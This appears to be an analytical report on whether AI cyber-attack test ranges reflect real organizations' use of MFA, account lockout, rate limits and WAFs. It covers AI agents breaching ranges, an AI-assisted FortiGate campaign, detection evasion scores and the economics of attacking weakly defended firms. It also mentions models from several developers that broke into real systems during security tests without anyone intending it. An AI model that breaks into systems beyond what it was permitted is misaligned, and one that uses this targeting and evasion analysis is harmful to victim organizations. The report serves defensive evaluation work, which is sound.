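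| Source | Incidents covered | Compromised credentials | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, via Security Point Break | All breaches | 13% | 31% |
| Mandiant | All investigations | 9% | 32% |
| Mandiant | Ransomware only | 10% | 27% |
| Sophos | All investigations | 42% | 16% |

The credential figures differ partly because Sophos and Mandiant use different definitions and have different clients. Sophos counts a case as compromised credentials whenever it knows that an attacker had a working password but doesn't know how they got it. Mandiant has a separate category for access that one criminal group passes to another, and some of those cases probably began with a stolen password. Mandiant's most frequent clients were technology and financial companies, which tend to have more MFA than the small and medium-sized firms that make up most of the Sophos data.

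The closest these reports get to measuring lockout and rate limits is counting incidents that involved password guessing. Sophos traces 15.6 per cent of its incidents, or 103, to brute-force attacks. That share should be fairly reliable, because guessing is the easiest identity attack for its investigators to confirm. Mandiant gives 20 per cent for ransomware, but its percentages for ransomware entry routes are consistent with a total of only 30 cases, so this is probably about six. In each case, a login accepted guesses until one worked. The percentages don't show whether the system had no lockout or the attacker sprayed passwords slowly enough to stay under the threshold.

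Cisco Talos found that the lack of a rate limit on outgoing email helped attackers spread in almost 15 per cent of cases in the second quarter of 2026. In one case, attackers sent more than 6,600 phishing and spam messages from a single employee's mailbox.

Exploited vulnerabilities are poor evidence of missing WAFs, because many of the systems involved don't sit behind one. Johnson reports that attackers mainly exploited devices at the edge of the network, such as security gateways. Sophos could confirm the vulnerability in 52 cases, and 35 of those involved the same flaw in SonicWall's firewall software.

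The flaws Mandiant saw most often were in web application servers, including Microsoft SharePoint, and a WAF can filter traffic to those servers. But attackers were using these flaws before vendors had fixes, when a WAF might not have had a suitable rule either. Cisco Talos recommends a WAF with rules for known attack patterns, which would help more once a flaw is public.

### What insurers learn from applications and claims

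Cyber insurers commonly ask on their application forms whether a company uses MFA for remote access, email and administrator accounts, and they may charge more or refuse cover if it answers no.

The Marsh McLennan study of such answers, published in 2023, found that organizations with MFA on all their critical data, remote access and administrators' accounts were 1.4 times less likely to be successfully attacked. If that were the true ratio and 30 per cent of organizations lacked MFA, only 37.5 per cent of victims would lack it, far fewer than the 60 per cent in the example above. MFA could be more protective than the study found, because some applicants that said yes may not have had it everywhere they claimed, and break-ins at those organizations would make it look less effective than it is.

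Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), from the insurer Beazley's security company, has more recent figures on ransomware. Where investigators could tell how an attack began, the shares were:

| Way in | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised credentials | 67% | 47% |
| Exploited external service | 14% | 28% |

The credential share fell while reported ransomware incidents rose by 38 per cent, so the fall doesn't show that companies had secured their logins. For every 100 incidents in the second quarter, there were 138 in the third. If the cases with a known entry route were typical, credential attacks barely changed, from 67 to about 65, while attacks through exploited services rose from 14 to about 39.

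Beazley Security also saw attackers get past MFA by stealing sessions and registering their own devices on victims' accounts. It concluded that passkeys combined with two restrictions on how and where people sign in would have prevented most of that quarter's identity attacks.

An insurer that relies on an applicant's word may learn that the applicant was wrong only when a claim arrives. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, declared in its application to the American insurer Travelers that it used MFA, then suffered a ransomware attack in May 2022. Travelers sued in July, telling the court that MFA protected only the company's firewall, not its server, and asking to cancel the policy. The two sides agreed to void it in August, so no judge ruled on whether the declaration was false.

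According to Travelers, the manufacturer had MFA on only one system but answered as if it had more. Such answers can be honest mistakes. The Sophos investigators met victims who believed that MFA was on, and a manager at one of those companies would have signed the same declaration in good faith.

False declarations of MFA will be more common among claims than among policyholders. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who all declare MFA, but 50 don't have it. If 2 per cent of those with MFA make a claim in a year and the risk without it is 3.5 times as high, the insurer can expect 19 claims from the 950 with MFA and 3.5 from the 50 without it. Those 50 are 5 per cent of its customers but account for about 16 per cent of its claims.

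### An AI-assisted attacker and the FortiGate firewalls

Most incident reports leave out failed attempts, but *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud computing company AWS, includes some because the attacker left attack plans and working notes on a publicly accessible server. AWS published it on 20 February 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026).

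Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGate devices are Fortinet firewalls that many companies also use as VPN gateways. AWS did not see the attacker exploit any vulnerability in them. The devices' management pages were open to the internet and accepted weak or commonly reused passwords with no second factor. AWS doesn't discuss account lockout, which might not have helped much if the right password was among the first few guesses.

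AWS thinks the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill, motivated by money. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, and took complete password databases from some victims' Windows domains. The attacker's notes also record repeated failures at other organizations, because they had patched the targeted services, closed the necessary ports or ran versions without the flaw. AWS says the attacker usually moved on to easier targets after these failures.

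In one case, the attacker's final assessment was that the key systems were "well-protected". That organization was already a confirmed victim, so its defences had let the attacker in but stopped them from getting further. Patching and closed ports were the main reasons for the attacker's failures that AWS describes, so those failures are evidence for good maintenance more than for any of the four controls.

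The campaign shows that hundreds of firewalls had no MFA, but not what share of firewalls lacked it, because AWS doesn't give the number of devices the attacker tried. The attacker got into one in ten devices if it tried 6,000, but one in a thousand if it tried 600,000. AWS also suspects that some organizations had several devices compromised, in which case there were fewer than 600 separate victims.

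Later in the year, Beazley Security investigated an intrusion carried out mostly by AI agents. The agents tried several vulnerabilities until they got in through one, then moved through the network and stole sensitive data. MFA on employees' logins wouldn't have stopped them from getting in this way.

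## How test ranges compare with measured coverage

AISI's two best-known ranges both start the AI agent inside the network, one by design and the other by mistake. Success on them therefore doesn't show that an agent can get past MFA on a public login page or a WAF in front of a website. AISI has said that nobody was defending these networks in real time. It is harder to tell whether the networks had the four controls.

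| Range | Starting point | Defences reported | Omissions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside the network | None named | Active defenders, defensive tooling, penalties for setting off alerts |
| Zero Energy | Inside, with no login credentials | Automated security controls, single sign-on | A security team, cloud systems, real users |
| AgentCyberRange, web tasks | A website's address | None named | None named |
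| AgentCyberRange, network tasks | The address of an entry point | Restricted routes between network layers, plus decoys, antivirus or monitoring in some ranges | None named |

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI deliberately left a route for it to find.

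Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model in AISI's April post, was the first to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed that range in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate on The Last Ones could be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent for the newer Anthropic model and from 7 to 65 per cent for GPT-5.5.

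That post calls the networks "undefended", while AISI's December post calls The Last Ones "weakly defended". Neither description makes clear whether accounts locked after failed logins or whether any server required a second factor.

An MFA prompt on an internal server could have made the range much harder to complete. The agent completed all 32 steps in 60 per cent of attempts, which implies an average success rate of 98.4 per cent per step if the steps are independent. Adding a prompt that the agent passed half the time would cut the completion rate to 30 per cent. The drop would be smaller if the agent could find a route around the prompt, as intruders often can on company networks.

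AISI also tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These were cheaper but did much worse, even with nobody monitoring the network. The best of them, GLM-5.2, kept pace with a leading Anthropic model from February 2026 up to step 11 and then stalled. A full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for the Anthropic model. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 but got less far. In mid-2026, an attacker using one of these open-weight models would probably have struggled on a network like this one, even without MFA or lockout.

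### Zero Energy

Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning its designers worked out how someone might attack it and planned defences accordingly. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI did not deliberately leave a route through the network. AISI spent five months on the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

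| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. This doesn't prove that it always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a one in 20 chance of 12 straight successes. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

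AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results measure what the models can do. An ordinary customer who asked the public version to attack a company should encounter refusals and monitoring. This difference matters for judging who could carry out such an attack today, but not for judging how realistic the network was.

The setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. If Zero Energy had a WAF or a rate limit at its outer edge, the models may never have had to deal with it.

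Public accounts of the range don't specify which of the four controls it contained. AISI's abstract names none of them, and Thesis9 mentions only "automated security controls". Zero Energy probably had at least one of MFA and lockout, because single sign-on can require a second factor and a network built to follow good practice would normally have a lockout threshold. But this is a guess from the design, and a solved range doesn't show that the models defeated either control.

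Lockout could have mattered more than the other three controls, because the models began with network access and no password. Under Microsoft's recommended settings, an attacker could make about 560 guesses at one account in 15.4 hours without locking it. With no lockout and a server that answers 100 attempts a second, the attacker could make 5.5 million guesses in the same time. However, AISI emphasizes the models' original security research, and an agent that finds a new flaw may not need to guess a password.

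The range is also smaller than most corporate networks, which gives an attacker less to search but also fewer forgotten machines and careless users to exploit. AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and it is just as difficult to say whether a real company with the same design would be harder or easier to attack.

### Ranges with a web entrance or active defenders

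AgentCyberRange, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests entry and internal movement separately. Its web tasks cover 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and the agent usually gets only a website's address. Its network tasks use eight simulated companies with 156 internal machines in total. Each company has about 20 machines, roughly the size of The Last Ones.

The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks. The network result is close to GPT-5.5's three completions in ten attempts on The Last Ones, but not directly comparable, because AISI only counts an attempt as a completion if the whole attack succeeds, while the benchmark score is the share of individual tasks solved.

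Hints raised the success rates to 33.0 per cent on the web tasks and 46.3 per cent on the network tasks. The most detailed hints for the web tasks gave the vulnerable addresses and the type of flaw at each. Knowing where to look roughly doubled the agent's success, so a range that provides this information can be unrealistically easy even if it has every common defence.

Some of the simulated companies have antivirus software, honeypots (decoy machines that reveal an intruder who touches them) or an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The agents got past some of the defences on individual machines, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs. The headline rate combines networks with and without these defences, so it doesn't show how much difference they made. The benchmark's design principles don't include MFA, account lockout, web application firewalls or rate limits,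 although real web applications may come with their own login limits.

The experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues isolates the effect of defenders better because the networks were otherwise the same. The attacker's success rates against AI defenders ranged from 0 to 55 per cent, and a company's actual protection presumably varies at least as much with the skill of its security team.

### The four controls side by side

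The comparison with real organizations is lopsided because MFA has the best adoption data, while lockout and rate limits have almost none.

| Control | In the ranges | In small firms | In large firms | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Not confirmed in any of them | Some MFA at 43% of UK micro businesses and about 63% of small and medium ones | Some MFA at 90% of large UK businesses; about 70% of users at Okta's larger customers | Good for whether a firm has any, fair for how many users it covers, weak for internal systems |
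| Account lockout | Not confirmed in any of them | No adoption figure; on by default in Entra ID, off by default in Active Directory | No adoption figure; same defaults | Good for defaults, almost none for actual settings |
| Rate limits | Not confirmed in any of them | No figure by size; 25–30% of 18,000 websites limited login attempts | No figure by size | Fair for website logins, almost none for staff logins and APIs |
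| WAF | Not confirmed in any of them | No reliable figure | On 34–48% of internet-facing systems | Fair for large firms, poor for small ones, very poor for whether it blocks attacks |

A control that is "not confirmed" may still have been present, and Zero Energy in particular may well have had some of the four. The Last Ones probably had fewer, given AISI's description, but that description covers its defences in general terms and doesn't address each control in turn.

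### Are the ranges too easy because these controls are normal?

This criticism is strongest for MFA at large companies. Nine in ten large British businesses have some MFA, so a simulated large company with none would be unusual.

Leaving MFA out of a range inflates an attacker's success less when the attacker has more passwords. Suppose a range begins at a company's login page, gives the agent one working password and has no MFA. The agent will always get in. At a real company where MFA covers a random 70 per cent of users, one stolen password would work 30 per cent of the time, so the range would overstate the chance of entry by a factor of more than three. With five stolen passwords, the chance at the real company rises to 83 per cent, and the range overstates it by only a fifth. These figures assume that the attacker can't get around MFA. An agent that could steal a session or trick an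 employee into approving a login would get into the real company more often.

A similar calculation puts a limit on what a missing WAF could do to the AgentCyberRange web score. If 47.7 per cent of sites had a WAF, as CyCognito found for large companies' cloud systems, and every WAF were perfect, the average success rate would fall from 16.1 to 8.4 per cent:

16.1 × (1 − 0.477) ≈ 8.4

If each WAF stopped only half of the successful attacks, the rate would be 12.3 per cent. The true figure is probably closer to this, because some WAFs only log attacks and some flaws are hard for any WAF to recognize. For example, the benchmark includes broken access control, where a site lets users open pages meant for someone else. A request that exploits this flaw can look normal.

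Leaving out WAFs could therefore make the web tasks up to about twice as easy as attacks on an average large company's sites. The difference could be greater for a flagship website, which is more likely to have a WAF. Neither calculation applies to The Last Ones or Zero Energy, where the agent started inside the network.

### How many networks resemble a weakly defended range?

The opposing view is that real defences are so patchy that a range without such defences is a fair model of many organizations. How plausible this is depends on which organizations the range represents.

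The Last Ones has about as many machines as a firm with a few dozen employees, but its four subnets are more typical of a larger firm. About 37 per cent of small and medium firms in the UK have no MFA. In the Netherlands, 21 per cent of firms with 10 to 50 employees had none in 2025. If small and medium firms are the right comparison, a range without MFA matches roughly a fifth to two-fifths of them on this one control.

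Fewer firms will lack several controls at once than lack any one of them, but the surveys don't show how many. If 37 per cent of firms have no MFA and half (an invented figure) have no account lockout, the share with neither could be anywhere from 0 to 37 per cent. It would be 18.5 per cent if the two were unrelated, but it is probably higher because weak precautions tend to go together, as they do among the smallest Dutch firms.

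According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC also called it "possible – perhaps likely" that these models could break into some British enterprise networks. It considers the risk greatest for organizations that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's more demanding guidance for essential services. The agency warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

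Most British businesses probably fall short of Cyber Essentials, since DSIT estimates that only 24 per cent have controls in all five of its technical areas. But most are very small and have nothing that the NCSC would call an enterprise network.

AI models have also broken into real systems without anyone intending it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did this during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as exposed credentials. These incidents show that some real systems are as easy to enter as a simulated one, but there is no count of the systems that the same models tried and failed to enter.

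Test ranges match measured coverage better inside a network than at its entrance. In Osterman's 2023 survey, two-thirds of organizations with at least 1,000 employees fully protected fewer than half of their types of internal system and access with MFA. Even a large company with MFA on nearly all its public logins can look much like The Last Ones to an intruder who is already inside.

This argument is weaker for all four controls together. Nobody has measured how many Windows domains have lockout turned off, and WAF data for small firms are poor. It is reasonable to say that a sizeable minority of firms lack MFA, but there isn't enough evidence to say that a sizeable minority lack all four.

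### Does detection matter more once the agent is inside?

Most of the four controls do little after an intruder has got in, whereas detection and response can stop an intruder at any point, so they could stop more intrusions than a single login check. For example, if defenders had a 5 per cent chance of catching and removing the intruder at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, 19 per cent of intrusions would survive all 32 (0.95³²). With a 2 per cent chance at each step, 52 per cent would survive, about the same share as would get past one unavoidable MFA prompt that stops half of all intruders.

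The chances are invented, and real alerts come in bunches because one noisy action can set off several. But even a mediocre security team gets many opportunities to catch a long attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a fall in success that is consistent with a large effect, though their AI defenders also fixed weaknesses.

Further evidence comes from the company Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two OpenAI models that had opposite results on Zero Energy:

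| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but they were almost equally good at evading detection, so stealth evidently doesn't explain the difference. Evading detection is also the skill that has improved least. Adding a competent security team to a range would test that skill, and might lower the newer models' scores considerably.

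Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, but the two organizations used different targets. AISI's range had no security team, and its outer defence wasn't properly tested because of the setup error.

The NCSC expects that attacks like the one on Zero Energy would probably be detectable. Detection helps a company only if someone notices the alert and acts on it quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack that began at 11 pm could be over before the office opened. Some real networks are monitored as poorly as the ranges, including that of one of the two critical infrastructure organizations in The Hacker News report.

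Lockout and MFA can still affect an agent that starts inside the network. If a company requires all administrators to go through a jump host with MFA, a range that omits that MFA could distort the result as much as one that omits the security team. For most other companies, omitting the security team probably distorts the result more.

### Attackers who can choose their victims

How typical a defence is matters less to an attacker who can pick whom to attack. DSIT's breaches survey equates the 43 per cent of UK businesses that identified a breach or attack with about 612,000 businesses. That implies a total of about 1.42 million. If 53 per cent of them have no MFA, the number without it is about 750,000:

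612,000 ÷ 0.43 × 0.53 ≈ 754,000

Each percentage point represents about 14,000 businesses, so if the survey overstated MFA use by five points, the number without MFA would be about 825,000. The estimate could instead be too high if many respondents didn't know that a contractor had set up MFA. Either way, an attacker who will take any victim has hundreds of thousands of businesses to choose from and can skip those with MFA. The criminal in the FortiGate campaign did much the same, usually moving on after a failure.

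An attacker who wants a large ransom has far fewer targets, because around 650,000 of the 750,000 businesses without MFA are micro businesses and only several hundred are likely to be large. Lacking MFA also doesn't guarantee that a business will be breached, since the attacker still needs a password or a vulnerability.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker with many possible targets. Suppose an AI agent could break into 5 per cent of businesses chosen at random. In 100 attempts, it would have a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success and would succeed five times on average. If each attempt cost $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, the attacker would spend $16,800, or $3,360 per victim. That price is illustrative, because AISI used a model without safeguards and gave it a head start inside the network. But the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable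 level during 2027, and nobody can enforce a developer's safeguards on a model an attacker runs privately.

There are signs that attackers have begun to work like this. In September, Martin reported that officials had not yet seen a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate of software fixes. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and blamed widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap models. Attackers looking for easy victims would produce this pattern, but the NCSC did not say how many organizations had resisted the same tools.

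Someone who wants to break into a particular bank can't switch to an easier target among those 750,000 businesses if the bank has MFA on every login. Making 100 attempts at the bank also differs from making one attempt at each of 100 businesses, because a defence that stops the first attempt at the bank will probably stop most of the others. To estimate this attacker's chances, testers would need a range that copies the bank's own controls and security team.

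The attacker may still be able to choose how to reach the bank. If 20 suppliers have access to the bank's systems and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having no MFA, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one has none. The bank can remove much of this advantage by requiring MFA at its own gateway, so that a password stolen from a supplier isn't enough to log in.
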